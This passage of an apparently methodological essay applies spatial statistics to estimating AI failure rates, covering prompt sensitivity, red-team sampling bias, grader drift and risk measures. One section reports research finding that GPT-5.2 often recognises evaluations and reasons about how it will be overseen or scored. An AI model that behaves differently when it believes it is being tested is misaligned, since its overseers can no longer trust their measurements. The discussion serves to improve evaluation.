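Suppose failure rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the nugget makes up three-quarters of the variance. Knowing the exact failure rates of a hundred near-duplicates of a prompt would then hardly help an evaluator predict that prompt's own rate. The typical error would be 17 points, compared with 20 points for an evaluator who knew only the overall average.

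A large nugget does not cause this problem for a block average estimated from a random sample, because that estimate does not depend on similar prompts failing at similar rates. In this example, the standard error is 1 point with 400 randomly drawn prompts and negligible run noise.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found this pattern when they tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 different sets of instructions. When a language model graded the answers, average scores were stable. For example, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one set of science questions had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points across the 12 versions. But when people checked the answers to 300 of the questions, all 12 versions got the same verdict on only 73% of the questions. On a harder set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 52%.

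Averaging over prompts does not remove an error that affects them all, such as a grader that is too strict. In an analysis of the safety benchmark AILuminate, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance of the average to the choice of grader models and less than 0.5% to repeated runs. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that changing only the wording of the grader's instructions moved the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points.

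### Rewordings and small edits

The most direct evidence about the nugget comes from studies that change a prompt's form but not its meaning. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between versions of the same prompts, which helped make the case for testing with many prompts. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points.

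Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Hua and colleagues also scored Gemma 2's science answers with an older method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. With that method, the standard deviation across the 12 versions was 28 points instead of 0.5. Older studies often used rigid scoring of this kind, so their results are weak evidence that the models' answers got worse.

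Newer studies use more flexible grading and still find many questions where rewording changes whether the model answers correctly. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Adding blank space made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, and splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. Another language model checked that each rewording kept the right answer, but no person did, so some rewordings may have lost information that the tested model needed. That is unlikely to explain the effect of blank space.

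The paper's most striking figures may make the surface look rougher than it is, because they credit a model with a problem only if it solves every wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing on each of 20 wordings would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The effects of single rewordings are a better guide to the nugget. They are partly predictable, since the eight models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording lowered accuracy most (an average rank correlation of 0.77). An evaluator could include the kind of rewording as a known factor in the statistical model, which would leave a smaller nugget.

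*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to estimating the nugget for test questions. It divides the variance in a model's results into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. The variance between versions corresponds to the variogram at almost no distance, and the total variance corresponds to the sill. For some models, the variance between versions was up to half of the total. This is an upper limit on the nugget's share, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and could not subtract run noise.

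Their results also show that an edit that looks small to a reader can lower accuracy more than one that looks large. Among word-level edits, such as typos or stray spaces, the most damaging kind lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points on average, while the most damaging kind of paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points.

These studies all measure wrong answers. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) instead measures refusals, using about 10,000 harmless prompts built in groups of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By the paper's measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals conflicted strongly with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Two models with the same average refusal rate could therefore have very different variograms.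 However, the measure combines several differences in how a model processes two prompts, so it doesn't directly estimate how much their refusal rates differ.

### Predicting failures that five answers missed

The strongest evidence that similar prompts fail at similar rates in safety testing comes from *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, September 2026). The study tested two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of risky requests. It collected five answers per prompt, and then another 150 in a separate run.

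Qwen's rate of unsafe answers was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the deeper second run, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had given five safe answers, 790 (16.0%) produced at least one unsafe answer in the second run. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 such prompts (3.8%) did.

Broadwater and Broadwater then tried to predict these hidden failures from the first run alone. They trained a set of decision trees on each prompt's embedding and 35 features of its text, such as its length and reading difficulty. They scored each prompt with trees trained only on prompts with other intents, so that the predictions could not rely on near-duplicates. The table shows the number of hidden failures in the top-ranked 10% of prompts, divided by the number expected in a random 10%.

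| Method of ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Logistic regression, same features as the trees | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Share of the 20 nearest prompts with a failure in the first run | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Decision trees | 2.54 | 1.87 |

The third row is the most relevant to smoothness. Counting failures among a prompt's neighbours worked almost as well as the decision trees, so neighbours give some information about failure, but it is limited. The top tenth of the ranking contained only 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, and most of the prompts in it produced no unsafe answer in 150 attempts.

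Errors by the automated grader complicate these figures. One of the paper's two contributors scored 200 answers without seeing the grader's labels and agreed with it on 80.0% of them. Each prompt had 150 answers, so if the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, about 14% of prompts that never fail would appear to have a hidden failure. Gemma's figure was only 3.8%, so false alarms on its answers must have been much rarer than one in 1,000, but they could account for some of Qwen's 16.0%. The neighbours may also partly predict which prompts confuse the grader.

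This study and the rewording studies are compatible because they cover different distances. Broadwater and Broadwater kept prompts with the same intent together, which excluded the closest pairs, so their results show similarity at medium distances but don't measure the nugget. Failure rates could change gradually from one kind of request to another and still vary sharply from one wording to the next.

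### How much more alike neighbours are

There is more evidence from research on routers, which are programs that send each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well. Many routers choose a model by looking up how models performed on similar prompts. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) finds that models' rankings on two prompts agree less the further apart the prompts' embeddings are, with correlations between distance and agreement of −0.815 and −0.875 on two benchmarks. These correlations show that agreement falls steadily with distance, but they don't show how much the rankings agree on the closest prompts.

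*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) makes a more useful comparison, between prompts from the same benchmark and, where labels exist, the same topic. It defines a prompt's difficulty by the share of models that solve it. On RouterBench, a collection of seven benchmarks, a prompt's difficulty differed by an average of 24.6 points from that of its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding and 25.7 points from that of randomly chosen prompts, a reduction of only 4%. On a second collection, SPROUT, the figures were 18.6 and 24.7 points, a reduction of 25%. Embeddings identified the benchmark well, with over 95% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours coming from the same one. An evaluator may therefore be able to get much of what an embedding contributes by sorting prompts into groups, as the pooling view recommends.

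Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found a similar limit when they compared 21 routing methods. Simple nearest-neighbour lookup came within 0.1 points of the best method on average. But on each of five collections, even the best router was at least 10 points less accurate than a perfect choice of model for every prompt. They attribute these results to routers mostly learning which models are good overall, not which will succeed on a particular prompt.

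### Why text differs from ground

Atlanta has two dimensions, so spacing about ten stations along each direction of a square region takes 100 stations. The same spacing in ten dimensions would take ten billion. Embeddings have far more than ten dimensions, although failure may depend on only a few of them. Zhu and colleagues argue that the space of useful system prompts has few effective dimensions, but an evaluator would still have to find out which dimensions matter for each kind of failure.

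Unlike the distance between two street corners, the distance between two prompts depends on the embedding. *Semantic Distance Measurement based on Multi-Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) criticises the common assumption that one general distance measure suits every task. The choice of embedding may matter little on familiar kinds of prompts. When Lu and colleagues tried six embedding models, the accuracy of a typical router changed by less than a point.

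The choice of embedding matters more for new kinds of prompts. When Torti and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, most of a prompt's neighbours came from a single other benchmark, which was rarely the one that best predicted how the models would perform. On RouterBench, a router that used these neighbours did no better than always choosing the same model. Replacing the embedding with the internal state of a language model that had just read the prompt made the neighbours more useful and raised the router's score, which combines accuracy and cost, from 0.66 to 0.70.

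A single word can also change what counts as a failure. "How do I get into my email account?" is harmless, but the same question about "her" account may be a request for help with a crime. A model that answers both fails on the second, and a model that refuses both fails on the first. Either way, the failure rate is 0 on one prompt and 1 on the other, though they differ by only one word. Embeddings may not separate such pairs well. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) gives negation as an example, since some embedding models place a sentence and its opposite close together.

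### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to learn the distance between prompts from test results. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) treats two prompts as neighbours if decision trees trained on models' scores often sort them into the same final group. Huang and colleagues apply the same idea when they tune embeddings and when they estimate covariance from other models' scores. But learning finer differences takes a lot of data. Lu and colleagues increased their training set from 23,027 to 302,371 prompts, each with results from nine models, and also used larger embedding models and trained them for the task. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.24 points.

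A second remedy is to accept the roughness and give each prompt its own random term, as the malaria model does for villages. The term makes the intervals for untested prompts wider and more realistic. With many pairs of near-duplicates, the evaluator can estimate the term's size from only two runs of each prompt, by subtracting the average noise. The pairs could come from clusters like those of Llewellyn and colleagues, if the analysis lets failure rates differ within a cluster.

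The evaluator could also divide the prompts into regions, each with its own average or its own variogram, and let a new prompt belong partly to several. Torti and colleagues used a simple version with only averages. Their program estimates how much a prompt resembles each known benchmark, then combines each model's average results on those benchmarks, weighted by resemblance. With the original embedding, this raised the score on left-out benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.70 on RouterBench, about as much as changing the embedding did, but only from 0.75 to 0.76 on SPROUT. Separate variograms would require more data, since 20 regions would need 20 sets of close and distant pairs.

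### A test that would settle the question

None of these studies measures a variogram of failure rates for single prompts and then checks whether it predicts the average over a new block. An evaluator could do both with one set of data:

1. Draw 500 requests from real use, covering many topics, and write three rewordings of each. People check that the meaning has not changed.
2. Run all 2,000 prompts 20 times on each of five models, at the settings used in the real product. This takes 200,000 answers.
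3. Grade several kinds of failure separately, such as false statements, refusals of harmless requests and help with harmful ones. People check a sample of the grades.
4. Calculate a variogram for each model, kind of failure and embedding, and subtract the run noise.
5. Leave out one whole topic at a time, predict its average failure rate from the others, and compare the prediction with the observed rate.

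The fifth step should compare the map with two other estimates: the plain average of the other topics and a small random sample from the topic itself. If the map has smaller errors than both, and its 95% intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time, the mapping view is right for that kind of failure. If the nugget makes up most of the sill for every embedding, evaluators should use their runs for random samples and work with groups instead of distances. The answer could easily differ between kinds of failure, and a variogram from one region or month may not hold in another.

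The test would work only for fairly common failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, its 40,000 answers would contain about four failures, too few to estimate a variogram. An evaluator might measure a milder, more common fault instead, but would then have to show that the two occur on the same kinds of prompts.

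## Do results from testing hold in real use and over time?

Suppose an evaluator has measured a variogram on last month's cooking questions. To use it for chemistry questions or next month's cooking questions, they have to assume that the variogram stays the same. This assumption is called stationarity, and Risser (2016), in *Nonstationary Spatial Modeling, with Emphasis on Process Convolution and Covariate-Driven Approaches*, considers it rarely realistic for environmental data.

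A stable variogram is not enough to apply test results to a deployment, because both the shares of use *w*(*s*) and the failure probabilities *p*(*s*) in the weighted average *P* = Σ *w*(*s*) *p*(*s*) can differ between testing and use.

| What goes wrong | What differs | Can reweighting repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates vary gradually in one region and abruptly in another | The covariance used to estimate *p*(*s*) on untested prompts | No, though a random sample of real use avoids the problem |
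| Users bring different requests | *w*(*s*) | Yes, if the tests cover those requests and the developer knows their shares |
| The model behaves differently when it recognises a test | *p*(*s*) | No |
| The system or its graders change | *p*(*s*), or the measurement of it | No |

### When the mix of requests changes

Williams and colleagues say that conversations change because of new applications, world events, newly connected tools, seasons, and privacy rules that alter which conversations a developer may sample. If the tests cover the new mix, the developer only has to update the weights on the test results.

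New weights are not enough if the requests within a group change. If people start giving the model harder programs to write, the failure rate for coding is out of date, and the developer needs new tests or finer groups.

### Monitors placed where pollution is high

Test prompts also differ from real requests because testers often pick prompts they expect the model to fail on. Spatial statisticians call this preferential sampling. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2010), in *Geostatistical inference under preferential sampling*, define it as any statistical dependence between the surface being measured and the choice of measuring locations. If an agency puts its monitors where it expects dirty air, a standard map will overstate pollution in the places between them.

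Diggle and colleagues measured the effect by simulating surfaces with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. They took readings at 100 locations and predicted the value near the centre of the map. With random locations, the average error was close to zero (95% interval −0.01 to 0.06). When locations with high values were more likely to be sampled, the predictions were too high by about 1 on average (0.95 to 1.15). When locations were clustered independently of the surface, there was no clear bias, but the typical error was about twice as large as with random locations.

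Preferential sampling also biases the variogram. Readings taken mostly where the measured value is high differ less from one another than readings from random places. A variogram calculated from successful attacks alone would therefore underestimate how much failure rates vary between prompts.

Shaddick and Zidek (2012), in *Unbiasing estimates from preferentially sampled spatial data*, found this problem in Britain's monitoring network for black smoke, a measure of soot. They followed 624 sites operating in 1970, of which 193 remained in 1996. From 1982 onwards, sites with higher past readings were more likely to stay open, so the network increasingly overstated pollution. To correct for this, they used each site's earlier readings to estimate its probability of staying open, then weighted the remaining sites by one divided by that probability. For 1987, the correction reduced the number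 of sites above a European guide value from 15 to 7. The closed sites have no later readings, so nobody can check the corrected number directly.

A benchmark can develop the same bias if its maintainers drop the prompts that every model passes. The average failure rate then rises even if no model has changed. An evaluator would need the dropped prompts and their past results to correct this bias.

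### Why reweighting by topic does not correct red-team results

Writing extra prompts on risky topics is not a problem in itself, because poststratification corrects for it. Diggle and colleagues do not count sampling as preferential when a known factor explains the choice of locations, and here the topic explains the choice of prompts.

But red teamers also look for the worst prompts within each topic. Suppose some prompts are traps, on which the model fails half the time, and it fails on 0.1% of all others.

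| Topic | Share of use | Traps in real use | Traps in the test | Real failure rate | Test failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 20% | 2% | 60% | 1.1% | 30.0% |
| Cooking | 80% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.15% | 10.1% |

With equal numbers of test prompts on each topic, the raw failure rate is 20.1%. Reweighting by topic lowers the estimate to 14.1%, still about 41 times the true rate of 0.34%. No weighting of these two topics could bring the estimate below 10.1%, the test failure rate for cooking.

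Finer topics would help only if they separated the traps from the other prompts. The developer would also have to know what share of real requests are traps, which is the hardest number to obtain. The earlier example of poststratification assumed that the developer knew this share was 1%. The developer could estimate it by drawing real requests at random and having people sort them by a written definition of a trap, without seeing the model's answers.

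### A joint model of locations and values

When nobody can list the factors behind the choice of locations, the locations themselves can serve as data. Diggle and colleagues combine three assumptions:

- The surface *S*(*x*) is a Gaussian process with mean zero.
- The density of measuring locations at *x* is exp(α + β*S*(*x*)).
- A reading at *x* is normal, with mean μ + *S*(*x*) and variance τ².

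β measures the preference. If it is zero, the locations carry no information about the surface and the standard method is valid. In the simulation above, β was 2, so a place where the surface was one unit higher had e² (about 7.4) times as many monitors. For pass/fail results, an evaluator could use μ + *S*(*x*) as the log-odds of failure.

If β is positive, a gap in the map is evidence of low values. In AI evaluation, a region where red teamers wrote no prompts would count as probably safe. This makes sense only if the testers are good at guessing where the model is weak.

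A survey of lead pollution in Galicia, in northern Spain, shows that experts' choices of where to sample can be misleading. In 1997, scientists measured lead in moss at 63 locations, sampling more densely where they expected lead levels to change sharply. Most of the locations were in the industrial north. Yet Diggle and colleagues estimated β at −2.2, meaning that the survey favoured places with less lead. In the raw data, too, the average logarithm of lead was lower in the north (1.38) than in the thinly sampled south (1.62). Allowing for this preference raised the highest predicted concentration from 6.0 to 7.7 micrograms per gram.

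This conclusion depended on a second survey in 2000 of 132 locations on a nearly regular grid. The 1997 data alone gave an imprecise estimate of β. Even with both surveys, the estimate would have been positive if the analysis had assumed the same average pollution in both years.

A developer would therefore need a random sample of real requests alongside the red-team results. Such a sample already gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, so the main use of the joint model would be to combine it with the red-team results and learn more about where failures occur. The evaluator would have to record:

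- every prompt the testers tried, including those the model handled well
- the order of the attempts, and which results the testers had seen before writing each prompt
- the testers' instructions and the time they spent on each topic
- the prompts they could have chosen, or a random sample of real requests to represent them
- the version of the model, scaffold and safeguards at each attempt

A published collection of successful attacks usually lacks most of the records needed to work out each prompt's probability of selection. Shaddick and Zidek's weighting method requires this probability to be known and above zero for every prompt, so weighting cannot account for kinds of requests that the testers would never have written.

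Hsiao (2025), in *Statistical approaches for understanding and addressing preferential sampling in model-based geostatistics*, describes the joint model as current practice, with few alternatives. The joint model is not always necessary. *Assessing Preferential Sampling in Retail Survival Data* (2026), a study of shop closures in Tokyo, treats the strength of the preference as something to test rather than assume. When Diggle and colleagues repeated their simulation with the weaker preference and noisier readings estimated for Galicia, the bias was only about −0.1. In red teaming the preference is strong by design, so an evaluator should expect the preference to matter.

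### When the model can recognise a test

Even if test requests perfectly represent real use, the results can be misleading if the model behaves differently when tested. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with six groups of traditional tests, including coding benchmarks, mathematics questions and tests for scheming. They used three measures. For one, separate calls to GPT-5.2 classified each full transcript as coming from a test or from real use. For the other two, monitors read the model's reasoning.

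| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons about how others will oversee or score it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model says in its reasoning that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.2 on openings from its own real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

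The detector's results show how recognisable the tests are, but not how often the model noticed it was being tested while working. The detector was asked a direct question and could see the whole transcript. Its reasoning often relied on the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

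These results also don't show how much awareness of being tested changes the failure rate. The monitors judged that awareness affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. But those tests also put the model in unusual situations, which could themselves change its behaviour. The direction of any effect is also uncertain, since a model might be more careful because it expects someone to check, or less careful because it thinks the harm is fictional.

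Reweighting cannot remove the effect. At a detection rate of 98.9%, only 11 of 1,000 test transcripts look like real use, and an estimate based on those 11 would be almost useless. Replaying real conversations works better for ordinary requests. For a dangerous situation that has never occurred in the developer's traffic, testers still have to invent a scenario, and the model may recognise it as a test.

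### Changes during a deployment

A failure rate can also go out of date after release. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly misbehaviour rates within single deployments with the change from one release to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive deployments. For the categories that varied most, above the 75th percentile, the change between deployments was larger. A new release can therefore greatly change the rates of a few kinds of failure, while most others change less than they do from week to week.

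Users may not have been the only cause of the weekly changes. OpenAI updated the product's standing instructions and made other adjustments during the deployments, and chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. At a rate of 10 failures per 100,000, an average week would have about three failures, so a rise from two to four could easily happen by chance.

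A developer who compares the old model's rate in January with the new model's rate in March may mistake a change in the conversations for an effect of the new model. Running both models on the same recent conversations avoids this, provided the test environment affects both equally.

Graders can change as well. OpenAI's graders for its difficult prompts had changed since GPT-5's release, so Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 results that had been recomputed to be comparable with those of later models. Otherwise, a stricter grader could have made a later model look less safe by comparison.

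### An improvement hidden by new reviewers

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found that a change of reviewers had almost completely hidden an agent's improvement. They studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, using a checklist with nine parts, such as delays, interruptions and sound quality. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch. Reviewer B joined in late May and then scored about half of each batch.

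On the same batches, reviewer B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below reviewer A's. From 9 May to 10 August, the agent's score on A's scale rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 because B scored a growing share of the recordings, which lowered the average by 0.34. Over the whole period, the raw scores rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month. The monthly rise was 0.102 after adjusting for reviewers and 0.124 using only A's scores.

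The adjustment works because both reviewers scored interviews from the same batches. Within a batch they were judging the same version of the agent, so the average difference between their scores measures the difference in strictness, as long as neither reviewer got harder interviews. If B had replaced A completely, nobody could have told whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent.

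A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because the gap between A and B depended on what they were scoring. B scored delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than A, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, and B reported fewer critical failures. The gap in overall scores also varied between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90. Zhang and Esposito therefore trust the adjusted scores to show the general direction over several months, but not the exact level in one batch.

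Some of the improvement may have come from changes in the mix of interviews rather than in the agent. The share of interviews for software and engineering jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, and from June more applicants came from sources other than referrals. But support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which supports the direction of the adjusted trend.

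Zhang and Esposito point out that a new version of an automated grader is, in effect, a new reviewer. A developer can easily create overlap between the old and new versions by running both on the same saved transcripts. People should also check a sample, because both versions may share a fault.

The study also estimates how long a result stays useful. It assumes that the agent's reliability changes by a random amount each week, with variance *q*. If *V* is the variance of the estimate just after a test, its variance *t* weeks later is *V* + *qt*. The uncertainty therefore reaches the size of a change *D* after

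*t* = (*D*² − *V*) / *q*

weeks. Across transitions without a logged software release, the standard deviation of the weekly change was 0.086, and the largest change around a release was 0.20. This gives about five weeks, although the 95% interval runs from one week to 21. Most of the unexplained movement in the overall score happened in a single step in late May. Without it, the data are consistent with no drift at all, so five weeks is a rough guide for this agent and not a general rule.

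### Covariance that differs between regions

Spatial statistics has several ways to handle a surface that is smooth in one region and rough in another. The one that Gelfand and colleagues suggest for block prediction builds the surface from several stationary processes:

*Y*(*s*) = Σ *a*ᵢ(*s*) *Y*ᵢ(*s*)

The weight *a*ᵢ(*s*) says how much process *i* contributes at *s*. If the processes are independent and process *i* has covariance function *c*ᵢ, then

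cov(*Y*(*s*), *Y*(*t*)) = Σ *a*ᵢ(*s*) *a*ᵢ(*t*) *c*ᵢ(*s* − *t*)

Suppose one process describes cooking, with covariance exp(−*d*) at distance *d*, and another describes chemistry, with covariance exp(−10*d*). At a distance of 0.2, two cooking prompts have a correlation of 0.82 and two chemistry prompts have a correlation of 0.14. A question about the chemistry of baking might get a weight of √½ on each process. At the same distance, its correlation is 0.58 with a cooking prompt and 0.10 with a chemistry prompt. The evaluator can use this covariance in the block formulas without changing anything else.

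Another remedy, called deformation, stretches the map until one covariance function fits everywhere. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they tuned an embedding on test results. Most deformation methods need repeated measurements of the same places, as Risser notes, and the main exception needs very dense data. Atlanta's ten stations reported every day, but an AI benchmark usually provides one set of results per model, and its prompts may change before the next release.

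Results from other models can substitute for repeated measurements, but only if the new model's failures follow a similar pattern. The analysis could also fit differences that aren't real. Fuentes and Patterson warn that preferential sampling, a badly modelled average, changing support or uneven measurement error can all look like nonstationarity. For example, if red teamers wrote the chemistry prompts and ordinary users wrote the cooking prompts, the variograms for the two sets might differ because of who wrote the prompts rather than their subject.

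For changes over time, Fuentes and Patterson describe a model with two equations:

*Z*ₜ = *A*ₜ*Z*ₜ₋₁ + *η*ₜ

*Y*ₜ = *H*ₜ*Z*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

Here *Z*ₜ could hold the log-odds of failure for each kind of request in week *t*. The matrix *A*ₜ describes how they carry over from one week to the next, *η*ₜ is unpredictable drift, *H*ₜ links them to that week's measurements *Y*ₜ, and *ε*ₜ is measurement error. If the measurements were passes and fails, the second equation would need a different form. Zhang and Esposito's drift model is the simplest case, with a single value for the whole agent. A model with a value for each kind of request could describe a safeguard that improves answers about weapons without changing those about cooking. The model that Gelfand and colleagues fitted to Atlanta would represent such a change poorly, because its product form assumes the same spatial pattern of correlation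 at every time lag.

Evaluation data could probably support the fuller version for a few broad groups and fairly common failures. A developer might collect 10,000 answers a week by running a fixed panel of 500 prompts 20 times. A failure rate of 1% would then produce about 100 failures a week, enough to measure the panel's overall rate to within about 10% of its true value. If the rate were one in 10,000, there would be about one failure a week, too few to track drift in any group. Zhang and Esposito's wide interval for a single drift rate, based on 14 batches, suggests that estimating separate rates for dozens of groups would take years of data. Estimating a separate covariance function for each region of an embedding is even less realistic when failures are rare.

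### Paired measurements across releases

A developer could rely on a biased test if the bias stayed the same from one release to the next. If a test always showed 1,000 times the real failure rate, the developer could divide the result by 1,000. Williams and colleagues published rates that allow a small check of whether the bias stays the same for OpenAI's difficult prompts. The table shows the failure rate on those prompts divided by the rate in real use.

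| Kind of failure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 1,200 | 1,300 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Harassment | 750 | 420 | 340 | 330 |
| Hate | 1,000 | 420 | 120 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 78 | 120 | 44 | 61 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 370 | 690 | 580 | 0 |

The ratio was fairly stable for graphic violence. For hate, using GPT-5's ratio would have underestimated GPT-5.2's failure rate in real use by a factor of almost nine. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the difficult prompts but failed about 11 times per 100,000 replies in real use.

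If the logarithms of these ratios were independent draws from one normal distribution, a 95% interval for the next release's ratio would extend by a factor of about 2.2 in each direction for graphic violence and about 35 for hate. Some of the variation is chance, since GPT-5's real rate for graphic violence is based on only about 15 flagged replies. Four releases from one company cannot show which kinds of failure have a stable ratio in general.

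A better study would follow the same behaviours through many releases, from several companies:

1. Before each release, run the traditional tests and replay a random sample of recent conversations.
2. After release, measure the same behaviours in real use every week, with the same grader.
3. Keep a fixed set of transcripts, and have every new version of the grader score it alongside the old one.
4. Record the date of each change to the model, its instructions, tools and safeguards.
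5. Predict each real rate from the ratios in earlier releases, and count how often the 95% intervals contain it.

The developer could isolate the effect of recognition by taking requests from real conversations and giving the model each one twice, once in its original context and once in the format of a test, with the meaning unchanged. They would need roughly 2,300 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, and about 23,000 for rates of 0.1% and 0.2%.

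If the ratio for some kind of failure is stable, that would justify using the cheaper test to forecast that failure, as long as the product and its users did not change suddenly. If the ratio keeps changing, comparing the results in the two formats can help explain why. A gap between their failure rates that changes from release to release would point to the model recognizing the test, or to the format itself. If the two formats always give the same failure rate, the developer should look instead at the choice of test prompts, the test environment and the grader.

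## Is model-level risk an average?

Block prediction, random sampling and pooling all estimate an average failure rate. But a developer may want to know how likely a single disaster is, or how often the model fails on its worst prompt. The developer can work out only some of these quantities from the average alone.

### Five definitions of risk

As before, *p*(*s*) is the probability that the model fails on prompt *s*, *w*(*s*) is the prompt's share of use, and *P* = Σ *w*(*s*) *p*(*s*) is the average failure rate. Suppose that the model will give *n* answers and that a failure on prompt *s* causes a loss of *ℓ*(*s*).

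| Risk | Formula | Does it follow from *P*? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | *nP* | Yes |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ | Only if failures are independent |
| Share of use on prompts above a danger threshold *τ* | Σ *w*(*s*), over prompts with *p*(*s*) > *τ* | No |
| Worst case | the highest *p*(*s*) | No |
| Expected loss | *n* Σ *w*(*s*) *p*(*s*) *ℓ*(*s*) | Only if every failure is equally costly |

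For severe events, *P* has to be the rate of severe failures alone.

The expected number of failures is *nP* even if failures come in clusters, but the chance of at least one depends on the clustering. With a failure rate of one in a million and a million answers, the expected number is one. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%. If they always come in bursts of 100, for instance because a faulty update affects many users at once, the expected number is still one, but the chance of any failure is only about 1%.

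Expected loss is also an average, but of the loss from each answer. Suppose a model makes a $1 mistake in one of every 1,000 answers and a $1 million mistake in one of every 10 million. The expensive mistakes make up 0.01% of the failures and 99% of the expected loss. A random sample of a million answers would probably contain none of the $1 million mistakes.

### Dangerous prompts in safe-looking tasks

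Averages vary less than the values that go into them, so a developer can't use task averages to find the share of prompts above a threshold. Suppose the danger threshold is a 10% failure rate, 1% of prompts fail half the time, and the rest never fail. If the developer groups the prompts at random into tasks of 100, a typical task contains one dangerous prompt and has an average failure rate of 0.5%. A task would need more than 20 dangerous prompts to exceed the threshold, which practically never happens. The developer would therefore find no dangerous tasks, even though 1% of the prompts are dangerous.

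A low threshold causes the opposite error. About 63% of the tasks contain at least one dangerous prompt and so average above 0.1%, but still only 1% of prompts are above that threshold.

How much the spread narrows depends on how alike the prompts in a task are. If *V* is the variance between prompts and *ρ* is the correlation between failure rates in the same task, the average over *m* prompts has variance

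*V*(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) / *m*

In this example, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for prompts and 0.5 for task averages. If *ρ* were 0.2, the standard deviation for task averages would be 2.3 points. The two standard deviations would be equal only if *ρ* were 1, with the dangerous prompts all in the same tasks.

The average *P* does limit the share of use above the threshold *τ* to *P*/*τ*, because a larger share would by itself push the average above *P*. With an average of 0.5% and a threshold of 10%, at most 5% of use can be above the threshold.

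To estimate the share with the spatial method, an evaluator has to draw many plausible failure surfaces from the posterior, find the share of use above the threshold on each, and only then average the shares. The surfaces must include the nugget, or they will be too smooth and usually contain too few extreme prompts.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent's success rate on a task of many steps can be much lower than its average success rate on the individual steps. If the agent gets each step right with probability *r*, the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of *k* steps with probability *r*ᵏ. An agent that is 99% reliable on each step completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, and one that is 98% reliable completes it 36% of the time.

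An agent's average reliability per step is not enough to predict how often it completes a task. If every step in every task has a reliability of 98.5%, the agent completes 47% of 50-step tasks. If steps are perfectly reliable in half the tasks and 97% reliable in the other half, the average per step is the same, but the agent completes 61%.

The same calculation applies to harmful actions. An agent with a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step has a 4.9% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps.

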